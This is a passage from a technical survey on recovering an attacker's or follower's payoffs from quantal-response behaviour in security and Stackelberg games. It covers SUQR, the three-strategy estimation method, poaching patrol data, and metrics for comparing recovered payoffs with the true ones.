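after N observed rounds, where m and n are the two players' numbers of actions. The formula doesn't mention rare actions, but they are hidden in its constant. The margin that defines the confidence set contains one over the square of the smallest choice probability, where Theorem 2 has 1/ρ. The difference comes from the method of proof. Liao and colleagues bound the total error in the frequencies and then allow for the possibility that all of it falls on the rarest action, whereas Wu and colleagues use the fact that the count of a rare action also varies less in absolute terms.

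## Recovering an attacker's payoffs in security games

In a security game, the leader is a defender who spreads a limited number of guards over n targets, and the follower is an attacker who picks one target. The method of Wu and colleagues would be impractical here because it needs as many strategies as the defender has actions, and a defender with 9 guards and 24 targets has 1,307,504 ways to place them. The attacker mainly cares about a target's coverage, which is the probability that he meets a guard there. If his payoffs are linear in coverage, three strategies are usually enough to recover them, however many targets there are.

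Suppose the attacker gets a reward $R_t$ at target t if there is no guard and a penalty $P_t$ if there is one. With coverage $p_t$, his expected payoff is $R_t-(R_t-P_t)p_t$. Multiplying by λ gives the exponent in the logit rule:

$$u_t(p_t)=c_t+w_t\,p_t$$

Here $c_t=\lambda R_t$ is the target's attraction when unguarded, and $w_t=-\lambda(R_t-P_t)$ is the effect of coverage. Both are in log-odds, so the defender needs λ to convert them into payoffs.

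The small game happens to fit this description. Let leader action 1 guard targets 2 and 3, and let leader action 2 guard target 1:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff without a guard | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Payoff with a guard | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| $c_t$ (λ = 5) | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| $w_t$ (λ = 5) | −3.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

### How people weigh guards against rewards

Under the plain logit rule, extra coverage deters attacks more at gates where the gap between the attacker's reward and penalty is larger. With λ = 0.76, the value from the experiments with eight gates, raising coverage by 0.1 lowers the log-odds of an attack by 1.52 at a gate with reward 10 and penalty −10, and by 0.15 at a gate with reward 1 and penalty −1.

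Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, proposed a cruder rule that fits people better. In subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), the attacker adds up coverage, reward and penalty with fixed weights:

$$y_t\propto\exp(w_1p_t+w_2R_t+w_3P_t)$$

Coverage now has the same effect at every target, and the penalty counts even at an unguarded target, where the attacker could never incur it. The exponent is therefore no longer an expected payoff. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may use simple heuristics instead of multiplying payoffs by probabilities.

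They estimated weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty from 33 people who played ten games with eight targets and three guards. An extra 0.1 of coverage therefore offset about 2.7 points of reward. They then compared the predictions with people's choices in 100 other payoff sets. A chi-squared test at the 5% level found no significant mismatch in 51% of the sets for SUQR and in 8% for plain quantal response with λ = 0.76. SUQR is clearly better, although the test still rejected it in about half the sets. Adding the defender's own reward and penalty to the formula reduced SUQR's share from 51% to 44%.

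SUQR also led to better defences. An earlier method called MATCH, which limits the defender's losses without modelling the attacker's choices in detail, had beaten plain quantal response. Nguyen and colleagues compared MATCH with strategies based on SUQR in 22 games. The SUQR strategies did significantly better in 13 games, and MATCH did significantly better in one.

The weights varied between groups:

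| Players | Coverage | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | −9.85 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Israeli intelligence experts, 8 targets | −11.0 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | −15.29 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

A higher λ could explain why all the weights were larger, but not why their ratios changed. The weight on the penalty was 0.4 times the weight on the reward for the first group and about 0.65 times for the other two.

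Later experiments also support SUQR over plain quantal response, but cast doubt on its linear treatment of coverage. In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (Dehghani Abbasi, Short and colleagues, 2015), 167 people collected stars from metro stations while avoiding two patrolling officers. The typical error in predicting their moves was 0.187 for plain quantal response and 0.170 to 0.177 for versions of SUQR, though the simplest version's improvement was significant only at the 90% level. The error fell to 0.164 when the model allowed for people treating low probabilities as lower than they were and high ones as higher.

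Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) ran into the problem more directly in *A Game of Thrones*. Their players chose where to set a snare in a park with 25 cells and nine rangers. Fitting SUQR to the first round gave positive coverage weights, 2.876 in one park and 1.435 in another, as if guards attracted poachers. But the players avoided the most heavily guarded cells and chose ones with low to moderate coverage. A defender who trusted these weights would always guard some cells and leave the rest open to poachers. When Kar and colleagues replaced the linear term with an S-shaped function of coverage, the weight became negative.

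### Why two strategies fall one short

Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, allow each target its own $c_t$ and $w_t$, which covers both plain quantal response and SUQR and gives 2n parameters for n targets. Adding the same constant to every $c_t$ leaves the attacker's behaviour unchanged, so the defender can set $c_n$ to zero, leaving 2n − 1 unknowns. Each strategy she plays gives her n − 1 independent log-odds. Two strategies therefore give 2n − 2 equations, one too few, while three give 3n − 3, which is enough for any n ≥ 2.

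Without the missing equation, the defender may be unable to tell very different payoffs apart. Suppose the defender in the small game plays only her two pure strategies, with coverages (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The log-odds of an attack on targets 1 and 2, each relative to target 3, are 3 and 1 under the first strategy and −1 and 1 under the second. The true parameters, with $c_3$ set to zero, are w = (−3.5, −0.5, −0.5) and c = (2.5, 1, 0), but w = (−2, −2, −2) and c = (1, 1, 0) give the same four log-odds. She can't tell whether a guard at target 1 deters the attacker seven times as much as a guard at either other target, or just as much. Mixing the two strategies wouldn't help, because the coverage from any mixture lies on the line between the two she has already played.

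A defender who assumes equal slopes, as SUQR does, has only n unknowns. She can recover them from two strategies, provided that the change in coverage between the two differs across targets. If she knows the common slope, one strategy is enough.

### Solving for the payoffs

Call the three strategies p, q and r, and write $\ell_t(p)$ for the log-odds of target t against target n under p. The model says that

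$$\ell_t(p)=w_tp_t+c_t-w_np_n$$

Subtracting the equation for q removes $c_t$, and so does subtracting the equation for r:

$$\ell_t(p)-\ell_t(q)=w_t(p_t-q_t)-w_n(p_n-q_n)$$

$$\ell_t(p)-\ell_t(r)=w_t(p_t-r_t)-w_n(p_n-r_n)$$

These are two equations in $w_t$ and $w_n$. Eliminating $w_t$ gives

$$w_n=\frac{(p_t-r_t)\,[\ell_t(p)-\ell_t(q)]-(p_t-q_t)\,[\ell_t(p)-\ell_t(r)]}{\Delta_t}$$

$$\Delta_t=(p_t-q_t)(p_n-r_n)-(p_n-q_n)(p_t-r_t)$$

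The other parameters follow by substitution:

$$w_t=\frac{\ell_t(p)-\ell_t(q)+w_n(p_n-q_n)}{p_t-q_t},\qquad c_t=\ell_t(p)+w_np_n-w_tp_t$$

To try this on the small game, suppose the defender can now set the three coverages separately, with one guard who is always on duty:

| Strategy | Coverage | Attack probabilities | Log-odds against target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.312, 0.489, 0.199 | 0.45, 0.90 |
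| q | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.562, 0.341, 0.098 | 1.75, 1.25 |
| r | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.749, 0.176, 0.075 | 2.30, 0.85 |

For target 1, the determinant $\Delta_1$ is 0.3 × (−0.2) − (−0.5) × 0.5, or 0.19. Then

$$w_3=\frac{0.5\,(-1.30)-0.3\,(-1.85)}{0.19}=-0.5$$

$$w_1=\frac{-1.30+0.25}{0.3}=-3.5,\qquad c_1=0.45-0.05+2.1=2.5$$

The same steps for target 2 give $w_2=-0.5$ and $c_2=1$. The defender then divides by λ = 5 and learns that a guard lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.7 at target 1 and by 0.1 at each of the others. Without guards, target 1 is worth 0.5 more to him than target 3, and target 2 is worth 0.2 more.

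Without further assumptions, each row of the payoff table has its own unknown constant, so we can't recover how much a guard lowers the attacker's payoff. Here we assume that a guard at one target doesn't affect the payoff at another. This rules out most row shifts and leaves only one unknown constant for the whole game.

The remaining equation, for target 2, also gives a second estimate of $w_3$, and with n targets there are n − 1 such estimates. If they disagree by more than chance would explain, the linear model is wrong. This check is not possible with Wu and colleagues' minimum set of strategies.

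### When the three strategies aren't different enough

The method fails if $\Delta_t$ is zero. Each strategy gives a point in the plane whose coordinates are its coverages of targets t and n. The absolute value of $\Delta_t$ is twice the area of the triangle that the three points form, so $\Delta_t$ is zero when they lie on a straight line.

With two targets and one guard who is always on duty, they always do. The coverages add up to 1, so the log-odds of target 1 against target 2 are

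$$(w_1+w_2)\,p_1+(c_1-c_2-w_2)$$

This is a straight line in $p_1$. However many strategies the defender tries, she learns only its slope and intercept, so she can't tell how the slope divides between $w_1$ and $w_2$. The same line could come from an attacker who fears guards only at target 1, only at target 2, or equally at both. She can separate the two weights by sometimes sending the guard home, because the coverages then add up to less than 1. If she never intends to send the guard home, she doesn't need to separate them, because the line already predicts the attacker's response to every strategy she would use.

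With two targets and coverages that add up to 1, strategies chosen at random from the simplex do not satisfy the conditions set by Haghtalab and colleagues, who call these conditions very mild and argue that random strategies would satisfy them. With three or more targets, random strategies almost never make the determinant exactly zero, but they may make it small, and dividing by a small determinant magnifies errors.

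Their theorem makes this precise. Suppose that every $\Delta_t$ is at least Δ in size, that each target's coverage differs by at least ν between any two strategies, and that every attack probability is at least ρ. Then, with probability 1 − δ, the defender learns every $u_t$ to within ε at all levels of coverage if the number of attacks she sees under each strategy is of the order

$$\frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{\rho\,(\varepsilon\,\nu\,\Delta)^2}$$

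The constants in the proof are loose. For the example above, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they would require hundreds of billions of attacks per strategy, although about 50,000 would reduce the standard error of $w_3$ to 0.05.

### Simulated and human attackers

Haghtalab and colleagues tested the formulas on 50 simulated attackers for games with 8, 12 and 16 targets. They drew the slopes from between −3 and −1 and the constants from between 1 and 3. For each attacker, they generated 20 sets of three clearly different strategies for a defender with three guards, then predicted the attacker's response to 1,000 random strategies. With more than 2,000 attacks per strategy, the largest error in any attack probability averaged 0.02 or less. When they picked the three strategies at random, the error fell much more slowly as the number of attacks grew.

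An error of 0.02 is small in a game with eight targets, where the average attack probability is 0.125, but it is about a third of the average in a game with 16. People may also be harder to learn about than these attackers. The attackers' slopes were at most 3 in size, whereas Nguyen and colleagues estimated slopes of 9.85 or more for people, who would therefore attack heavily guarded targets much less often.

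Accurate attack probabilities don't guarantee accurate payoffs either. In the three-target example, 2,000 attacks per strategy would let the defender estimate each attack probability to within about 0.01, but the standard error of $w_3$ would still be 0.25, half the true size of $w_3$. Using all six log-odds at once by maximum likelihood would reduce that error only to 0.19.

The human data came from two earlier experiments, with 22 sets of payoffs in one and eight in the other. For each set of payoffs, people faced five defender strategies. Haghtalab and colleagues estimated the attacker's parameters once from the three most dissimilar strategies and once from the three most similar, and checked how well each estimate fitted the attacks. The dissimilar strategies gave the better fit for 19 of the 22 sets of payoffs in the first experiment and seven of the eight in the second.

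If dissimilarity made no difference and the cases were independent, a result as lopsided as 19 out of 22 would occur less than 0.1% of the time. Seven out of eight is weaker evidence. The scores also average over all five strategies, including the three used for estimation, so they partly measure in-sample fit. Each game had only 30 to 50 attacks, spread over about 25 targets in the second experiment. Many of those targets probably received no attacks, so the formulas would need smoothed counts.

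### From estimation errors to the defender's losses

Suppose that the defender's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and that she knows every $u_t$ to within ε, where ε is at most 1/4. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that planning with her estimates costs her at most 8ε compared with the best strategy:

1. Each exponent in the logit rule is off by at most ε, and so is the logarithm of the denominator. The logarithm of each attack probability is therefore off by at most 2ε.
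2. This means that each predicted probability is within a factor of 1 ± 4ε of the true one, so she misjudges the value of any strategy by at most 4ε.
3. She may overrate the strategy she picks by 4ε and underrate the best one by 4ε, which adds up to 8ε.

At ε = 1/4 the bound is 2, which is the most the defender could lose anyway, so it is uninformative. The example above, with 2,000 attacks per strategy, is close to this case. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, she would need ε = 0.0125 and hundreds of times as many attacks. Her actual loss would usually be much smaller than the bound, because her payoff changes little near its peak, so a slightly wrong strategy is nearly as good as the best.

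### Data from the wrong strategies

A defender who learns from old records can't choose which strategies they cover. Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2016), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, analysed this problem using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory. Their analysis assumes that past strategies were drawn at random from a distribution and guarantees accurate predictions for new strategies from the same distribution. For SUQR, the number of attacks needed grows only slightly faster than the number of targets.

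The weakness is that the defender's best strategy may be nothing like the ones in the records, as with the shop that had always mixed its price lists in the same proportions. To bound her losses, Sinha and colleagues have to assume that the data include strategies close to the true optimum and strategies close to the one she computes. They offer the need for such data as an explanation for earlier findings that models that predicted well could produce poor defences.

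The experiment by Kar and colleagues shows how costly this can be. After one round of play in one of their parks, they fitted a version of SUQR with S-shaped weighting and used it to set the next round's patrols. The defender's average payoff was −5.26, against −0.18 for a cautious strategy that used no model. Kar and colleagues blame the small range of situations that the players had faced, rather than the number of attacks. (They also found that players adapt to their own successes and failures.)

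The guarantee from Haghtalab and colleagues covers every strategy, even if the three strategies in the data were all bad. This is possible because they assume the attacker's response to coverage is linear, so measurements at a few points determine it everywhere. If the response is curved, as the S-shaped weighting suggests, the extrapolation is unreliable and the guarantee no longer applies.

Haghtalab and colleagues extend the method to curves. For polynomials of degree d, the method needs 2d + 1 strategies, and for any curve with slope at most L, it needs about 24L/ε. With a slope of 9.85, the size of SUQR's coverage weight, and ε = 0.1, that is about 2,400 strategies. Some of these must also cover certain targets equally, a condition that old records would rarely meet. They regard this extension as more theoretical than practical.

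### Learning only what the defender needs

Only some errors in the payoffs matter to the defender. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three targets, one guard and a rational attacker who values the targets at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The defender loses the same amount wherever an attack succeeds. Her best strategy is to cover each of the first two targets with probability 0.5 and leave the third uncovered, which makes all three equally attractive to the attacker.

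If the defender estimates the values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0, she gets the third target completely wrong but still chooses the best coverage. If she estimates 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24, she is much closer to the truth, but she moves some coverage to the third target and leaves the first two with 0.44 each. The attacker then picks one of those two and succeeds 56% of the time instead of 50%.

Perrault and colleagues train a neural network to maximise the defender's payoff rather than predictive accuracy. The network estimates each target's value to the attacker from features such as animal density. A solver then finds the best coverage for those values, and the method estimates how the attacker would respond to it. Finally, the method adjusts the network to raise the defender's payoff.

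A defender can estimate how an attacker would respond to untried coverage only if the attacker's choices are stochastic. Perrault and colleagues assume that the attacker follows subjective utility quantal response (SUQR) with a known coverage weight. The log-odds of attacks on different targets under a single past defender strategy then determine the attacker's target values up to an additive constant.

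Tests on records of human play compared the method with a network trained for accuracy. In tests that varied the number of attacks recorded per game, the method improved the defender's payoff by up to 28% with eight targets and 66% with 24. In tests that varied the number of games, the largest improvement with eight targets was 33%. The improvement was significant with 24 targets and borderline with eight. The method's predictions were worse overall, with cross-entropy 2% to 20% higher, but its errors were smaller at the targets that mattered most to the defender. However, the payoffs were calculated using SUQR attackers fitted to the records, since nobody replayed the games against the new defences. In simulations, the network trained for accuracy did as well as the method once it had enough data.

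Wang, Perrault and colleagues applied the same approach to smuggling networks in *Scalable Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Models* (2020). It suits a defender who only wants good patrols, but it is a poor choice for one who wants to know what the attacker values, because it is designed to tolerate errors that don't affect the defender's decision.

### What poaching records leave out

Wildlife parks have more data than most places that need guarding. Sinha and colleagues used records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, which they divided into 2,423 cells of one square kilometre. Rangers recorded 655 attacks by poachers in 2012. The three-strategy method would have 4,845 unknowns here, and at least 1,768 cells had no recorded attack. Even for a game with 16 targets, collecting 2,000 attacks for each of three strategies would take nine years at that rate.

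A model for a whole park therefore has to share information between cells, for example by assuming that cells with similar animal densities are equally attractive. Sinha and colleagues compared SUQR with a flexible model that assumes only that the attacker's response changes gradually with coverage, and found that the flexible model better predicted the number of poaching attacks in each cell. SUQR predicted better on cleaner data from an online experiment, with about 40 attacks for each of 16 strategies. They suggest that real poachers may behave in more complicated ways than online players, and that the experiment provided too little data for the flexible model.

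Haghtalab and colleagues also list three faults in the Ugandan records. Rangers miss many attacks, animal densities are uncertain, and nobody knows what mixed strategy the poachers were responding to, because the records show only where patrols went. They suggest treating all the patrols in a season as draws from one mixed strategy, and they prefer a few such strategies with many attacks each to many strategies with few. This works only if the poachers also saw the season's patrols as draws from one mixed strategy.

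Missing attacks bias the estimates as well as shrinking the sample, because rangers find more snares where they patrol more. Suppose that in the three-target example they find a snare with probability equal to the target's coverage. Under strategy p, they would find six times as large a share of the snares at target 1 as at target 3, which raises the apparent log-odds from 0.45 to 2.24. Applying the formulas to the distorted log-odds gives $w_1$ = +1.5 instead of −3.5, so guards would seem to attract poachers. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this. The defender would also have to model the chance of finding a snare.

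### Deployed patrol systems

The first patrol systems based on security games assumed perfectly rational attackers. Los Angeles airport police began using one, ARMOR, in 2007, and US air marshals followed with IRIS in 2009. An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013), in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, describe PROTECT, which they believe was the first real-world system with a quantal-response attacker. The Coast Guard had used it in the port of Boston since April 2011 and was testing it in New York. Yang (2012) developed PROTECT's core algorithm, which computes nearly optimal patrols against such an attacker, in *Designing Better Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*. A port has no long record of terrorist attacks from which to recover an attacker's payoffs.

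Poaching offers far more attacks to learn from. In *PAWS*, Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) describe the first deployed system to use SUQR, which they tried in Uganda in 2014 and then developed in Malaysia. But it did not use the attacks to recover a separate payoff for each place. For the first Malaysian patrol, the team set each cell's reward from counts of animals and signs of human activity, and spread these values to neighbouring cells that had no data. Attack data could help set the three SUQR weights, which measure how much poachers care about rewards in general.

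PAWS later moved towards predicting attacks directly. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes it as a machine-learning pipeline that finds areas at high risk of poaching and plans patrol routes. The data had as few as one positive example for every 200 negative ones. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reports that the system's predictions from earlier patrol logs led rangers in Cambodia to a hidden snare in 2019. Researchers still study quantal-response attackers, as in *Beyond Best Response* (2026), but these patrol systems used payoffs mainly as an input.

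## Comparing the recovered payoffs with the true ones

In a simulation, the researcher knows the follower's true payoffs and can check a recovered matrix against them. The obvious entry-by-entry comparison can make an estimate look better or worse than it is.

With 100 rounds of each leader action, the estimated payoffs for the small game are (0.609, 0.220, 0) and (−0.196, 0.205, 0), and their entries differ from the true payoffs by 0.24 on average. Putting 0.4 in every cell, without any experiment, would give an average error of only 0.18, although that table implies that the follower is indifferent between his actions. Worse data can also lower the average error. If the counts in the first row had been 86, 12 and 2 instead of 84, 12 and 4, the average error would have fallen to 0.20, while the estimated gap between actions 1 and 3 would have gone from almost exactly right to 0.15 too large.

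The follower's choices can't reveal the row constants, so the leader set the payoff of action 3 to zero in both rows. Almost all of the 0.24 comes from that convention.

### Logit distance

Wu and colleagues therefore shift each row by whatever constant makes it fit best, and only then measure the error. Their logit distance between the true matrix V and the recovered matrix Ṽ is

$$\Phi(V,\tilde V)=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{z}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|v_{ij}-\tilde v_{ij}-z\right|$$

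The best shift z for a row is the median of its differences $v_{ij}-\tilde v_{ij}$. To see why, suppose that more of the differences lie above z than below it. Raising z slightly then brings it closer to the majority and takes it further from the minority by the same amount each, so the total error falls. It stops falling when equally many lie on each side. (With an even number of actions, any value between the two middle differences works.)

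In the first row of the small game the differences are 0.191, 0.180 and 0.200. Subtracting their median, 0.191, leaves errors of 0, 0.011 and 0.009. In the second row the differences are 0.296, 0.295 and 0.300, and subtracting their median, 0.296, leaves errors of 0, 0.001 and 0.004. The six errors add up to 0.025, so their mean, the logit distance, is about 0.004. The distance is 0.17 for the table with 0.4 in every cell and 0.027 for the estimate from the counts of 86, 12 and 2, so the ranking now makes sense. The 0.004 was lucky, since a typical sample of this size would give roughly 0.03.

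### Other yardsticks

The logit distance is an average, so it can hide a serious error in a single payoff. In a 10 × 10 game, a distance of 0.01 could mean that every payoff is off by 0.01, or that 99 are exactly right and one is off by 1.

The maximum pairwise difference is the largest error in any payoff difference between two actions of the same player. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) uses it to compare whole games. Row shifts also leave it unchanged. For the follower in the small game it is 0.020, the error in the gap between actions 2 and 3 against leader action 1. Multiplying it by λ bounds the error in any predicted log-odds, here at 0.1. The bound also holds for mixed commitments, because mixing only averages the errors of the rows.

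If the leader doesn't know λ, she can't recover the scale of the payoffs, so it is fairer to judge only their relative sizes. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, subtract each row's mean, divide the whole matrix by its length, and measure the angle between the two resulting matrices. The angle is 0° if the original matrices differ only by row shifts and a positive scale factor, and 180° if one reverses all the preferences in the other. For the estimate above, the angle is 1.5°. The angle has no natural value for a follower who is indifferent in every row, because his centred payoffs are all zero and have no direction.

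Marris and colleagues also define a less strict distance that rescales each row separately. It suits questions about which responses are better against each pure strategy, but it misses differences that matter when the leader mixes. For example, doubling the second row of the small game would leave this distance at zero but move the point at which a rational follower switches actions from q = 1/2 to q = 2/3.

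A leader who only wants to forecast can compare predicted and actual choice probabilities. In the small game, the probabilities predicted from the estimate are never wrong by more than 0.01, whatever she commits to. But this comparison can miss large errors in the payoffs of rarely chosen actions. If λ = 16 and the leader plays action 1, she could believe that action 3 is worth 1 less to the follower than action 1 when the true gap is 0.6, and her predicted probability of action 3 would be wrong by less than 0.0001.

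### Distances from reward learning

Researchers who infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour have the same problem over many time steps. There, the ambiguity that Liu and Lin found in firms' profits goes by the name of potential shaping. It changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where Φ is now any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. If the future doesn't count (γ = 0), only −Φ(s) remains, which is a row shift.

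Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, explain why the simpler tests mislead. The plain distance between two reward functions can be large when they rank all policies identically, and tiny when they rank them in opposite orders, as when one function has very small values and the other is its negative. Accuracy on test data carries over only to similar data, and an agent that optimises the learned reward will move towards situations that the data didn't cover. One can instead train an agent on the learned reward and score it by the true one, but that takes a lot of computation, and a bad score may come from the training rather than the learned reward.

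A STARC distance compares two reward functions by replacing each with a standard representative of all those that differ from it only in ways that can't affect the ranking of policies, dividing each representative by its size, and measuring the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies the same way. Regret is the true reward lost by following the recovered function, as a share of the range of possible rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so worst-case regret is low if and only if the distance is small.

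STARC correlated better with regret than two earlier distances, EPIC and DARD, in a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation was 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. However, changing how EPIC measures size and distance cut its correlation to 0.052. In a simulated robot-arm task, sampling noise gave a distance of 0.90 between two reward functions whose true distance was zero. A pair with opposite signs gave 1.71, so the distances in that task were useful mainly for ranking.

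Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that STARC needs value functions, which can take almost as much computation as the training STARC was meant to avoid. EPIC and DARD take less computation but need rewards for most of the possible moves between states. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable moves, but an agent that walks one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their distance, SRRD, changes the averages in the first step so that missing moves distort them less.

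In a one-step game these refinements hardly matter. With γ = 0 and equal weight on every cell, the standard form of a payoff matrix is simply the matrix with its rows centred, and EPIC gives the sine of half the angle of Marris and colleagues. This is how the yardsticks compare for the small game, first with the correct λ of 5 and then for a leader who wrongly assumes 10:

| Yardstick | Question it answers | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
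|---|---|---|---|
| Average entry error | How different do the two tables look? | 0.244 | 0.314 |
| Logit distance | How wrong is a typical payoff, apart from row constants? | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Maximum pairwise difference | How wrong can a comparison of two actions be? | 0.020 | 0.296 |
| Angle | Are the relative sizes right? | 1.5° | 1.5° |
| EPIC distance | Would optimising the recovered payoffs do well by the true ones? | 0.013 | 0.013 |
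| Largest error in a predicted probability | Can the leader forecast his choices? | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances for data sets that include the true rewards. The logit distance is the natural choice for a leader who knows λ and wants the payoffs themselves. It is preferably reported together with the largest error.

### The experiments of Wu and colleagues

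All the experiments use synthetic games. By default, both players have ten actions and λ is 8. The follower's payoff matrix is

$$V=\alpha I+(1-\alpha)\,\Xi$$

where I is the identity matrix and Ξ is Gaussian noise rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The payoff margin α, normally 0.2, gives the follower a different favourite action for each leader action. A simulated follower answers the queries by the logit rule, and each result is an average over five random games.

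The usual standard-error formula predicts a logit distance of about 0.02 after 10,000 queries in such a game and 0.0007 after ten million. With ten million queries, Wu and colleagues found that PURE's error grew almost linearly with both the follower's and the leader's number of actions. The rank of the payoff matrix made little difference in their tests on 20 × 20 matrices with between 2 and 20 independent rows, because PURE doesn't use patterns across rows.

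Convergence is much slower at low λ. By the same standard-error formula, ten million queries at λ = 0.5 would leave an error of about 0.005, seven times the error at λ = 8. High payoff margins also slow PURE down, because wrong actions become rare. In the extreme case of α = 1 and λ = 8, the follower would take any particular wrong action only once in about 3,000 rounds.

Another experiment compared PURE's ten strategies with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 random strategies, using the same total number of rounds. PURE was clearly more accurate, especially for small λ. The similarity between random mixtures of ten actions explains this better than Wu and colleagues' point that spreading the rounds gives a less accurate estimate of each response. Their point can't be the main reason, because the likelihood pools all the rounds and doesn't require an accurate estimate for any one strategy. If the random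 strategies are spread evenly over all possible mixtures, and the follower's choice probabilities are about the same as under pure strategies, the variance of each estimated payoff is m times as large as with PURE, or ten times here. For large λ the gap narrows somewhat because the follower takes his rare actions more often against the mixtures. The result is therefore good evidence against random mixtures, but weaker evidence against using more than m strategies.

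PURE-Exp improved on PURE when the follower was more rational than usual, but its accuracy also fell as λ rose further, since blending can't help much once the follower almost never errs. In simulated security games, assuming that payoffs are linear in coverage sped up recovery considerably. With ten targets, this assumption reduces the number of unknowns from 90 to 19.

Wu and colleagues say they used simulations because the existing human data sets on quantal response in security settings are sensitive and proprietary, and they couldn't get access to them. Their method also needs responses to new queries, which a fixed data set can't provide, and such a data set contains too few observations. They add that measuring the error requires the true payoffs. In the simulations, the follower obeys exactly the rule that the leader assumes, with the λ that the leader was given. The experiments therefore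 show how quickly sampling error shrinks when the model is right, but they can't show whether the model is right for people.

### What the errors cost the leader

A leader may not care about any of these distances if her estimate leads to a good commitment. She can instead judge the estimate by her loss, the difference between what she could have earned knowing V and what she earns using the estimate.

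When the follower plays best responses, a small change in the estimate can make this loss jump. Suppose that in the small game, when the follower takes action 1, the leader earns 1 from her action 2 and 0.5 from her action 1, and that she otherwise earns nothing. She wants to play action 2 as often as she can while he still takes action 1, so her best commitment is q = 1/2, which earns 0.75. The estimate above puts the switching point at 0.508. If she commits to that, he still takes action 1 and she earns 0.746. But if the counts in the first row had been 85, 11 and 4, the estimated switching point would have been 0.495. A rational follower would then take action 2, and she would earn nothing. Against a logit follower with λ = 5, planning with either estimate would lower her payoff by less than 0.0001.

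She can protect herself by moving a little way past the estimated boundary. With 5% more weight on her action 1, the commitment of 0.495 becomes 0.52 and earns 0.74. Theorem 1 of Wu and colleagues turns this idea into a guarantee. It needs room to move, which they measure by the inducibility gap:

$$\sigma(V)=\min_{j}\,\max_{x}\,\min_{k\ne j}\,\big(\pi_j(x)-\pi_k(x)\big)$$

For each follower action j, the leader looks for the commitment that makes j better than every alternative by the widest margin. The gap is the smallest of these margins. The theorem assumes that the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that the logit distance is at most ε/(mn), and that the recovered matrix has a gap σ(Ṽ) of more than 5ε. She can then construct a commitment that earns within

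$$\frac{6\varepsilon}{\sigma(\tilde V)-2\varepsilon}$$

of the best possible payoff against a best-responding follower.

The construction starts from the strong Stackelberg equilibrium of the recovered game, in which the follower takes some action j. The leader mixes in the commitment that most favours j, with weight 3ε/σ. This gives j a lead of at least 3ε over the follower's other actions. Errors in the estimate can remove at most 2ε of that lead, so the follower still takes j. The extra mixing lowers the leader's payoff by at most 3ε/σ, and planning with the wrong game lowers it by at most another 3ε/σ. The final bound is slightly larger than this total because she knows only the gap of the recovered matrix, and the true gap may be smaller by 2ε.

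The small game doesn't meet the condition. The widest margins for actions 1 and 2 are 0.4 and 0.2, but action 3 is always worth 0.2 less than action 2, so the gap is −0.2. The example that Wu and colleagues use to motivate their paper, with follower payoffs of 0.9 and 1, has a gap of −0.1 and fails too. This is partly because the definition counts every action, while the proof needs a positive margin only for actions that a rational follower might take. A leader who is sure that action 3 is dominated can therefore ignore its margin and use 0.2.

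The accuracy condition is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a 10 × 10 game has a gap of 0.2, as the synthetic games would without their noise. The theorem then requires ε below 0.04, and so a logit distance below 0.0004. When ε is close to 0.04, the formula gives a loss of almost 2, which isn't useful because the leader can't lose more than 1. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, she needs ε = 0.0032 and a logit distance of 0.00003. At the rate estimated above, that would take about five billion queries.

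The condition is so strict because a logit distance is an average, so the proof has to allow for all the error falling on one payoff. But the proof uses the logit distance only to show that no payoff difference is wrong by more than 2ε. If the leader checks the maximum pairwise difference directly, she needs it to be at most 0.0065 for the same guarantee, which ten million queries should roughly achieve.

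The theorem also doesn't cover the noisy follower who produced the data. For this follower, the argument that Haghtalab and colleagues made for defenders still applies, and it doesn't require an inducibility gap. It shows that the leader loses at most 8ε, where ε is now λ times the largest payoff error that remains after shifting the rows to make that error as small as possible. In the small game this bound is 0.4, thousands of times the actual loss in the example above.

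### Checking an estimate when the truth is unknown

With a real follower, the leader has no true payoff matrix to compare with, so she has to test her estimate's predictions. She can fit the payoffs to some of the rounds and check how much probability the estimate gives to the follower's choices in the rest. It is best to hold out all the rounds played with certain strategies, because PURE's m strategies alone can't test the model.

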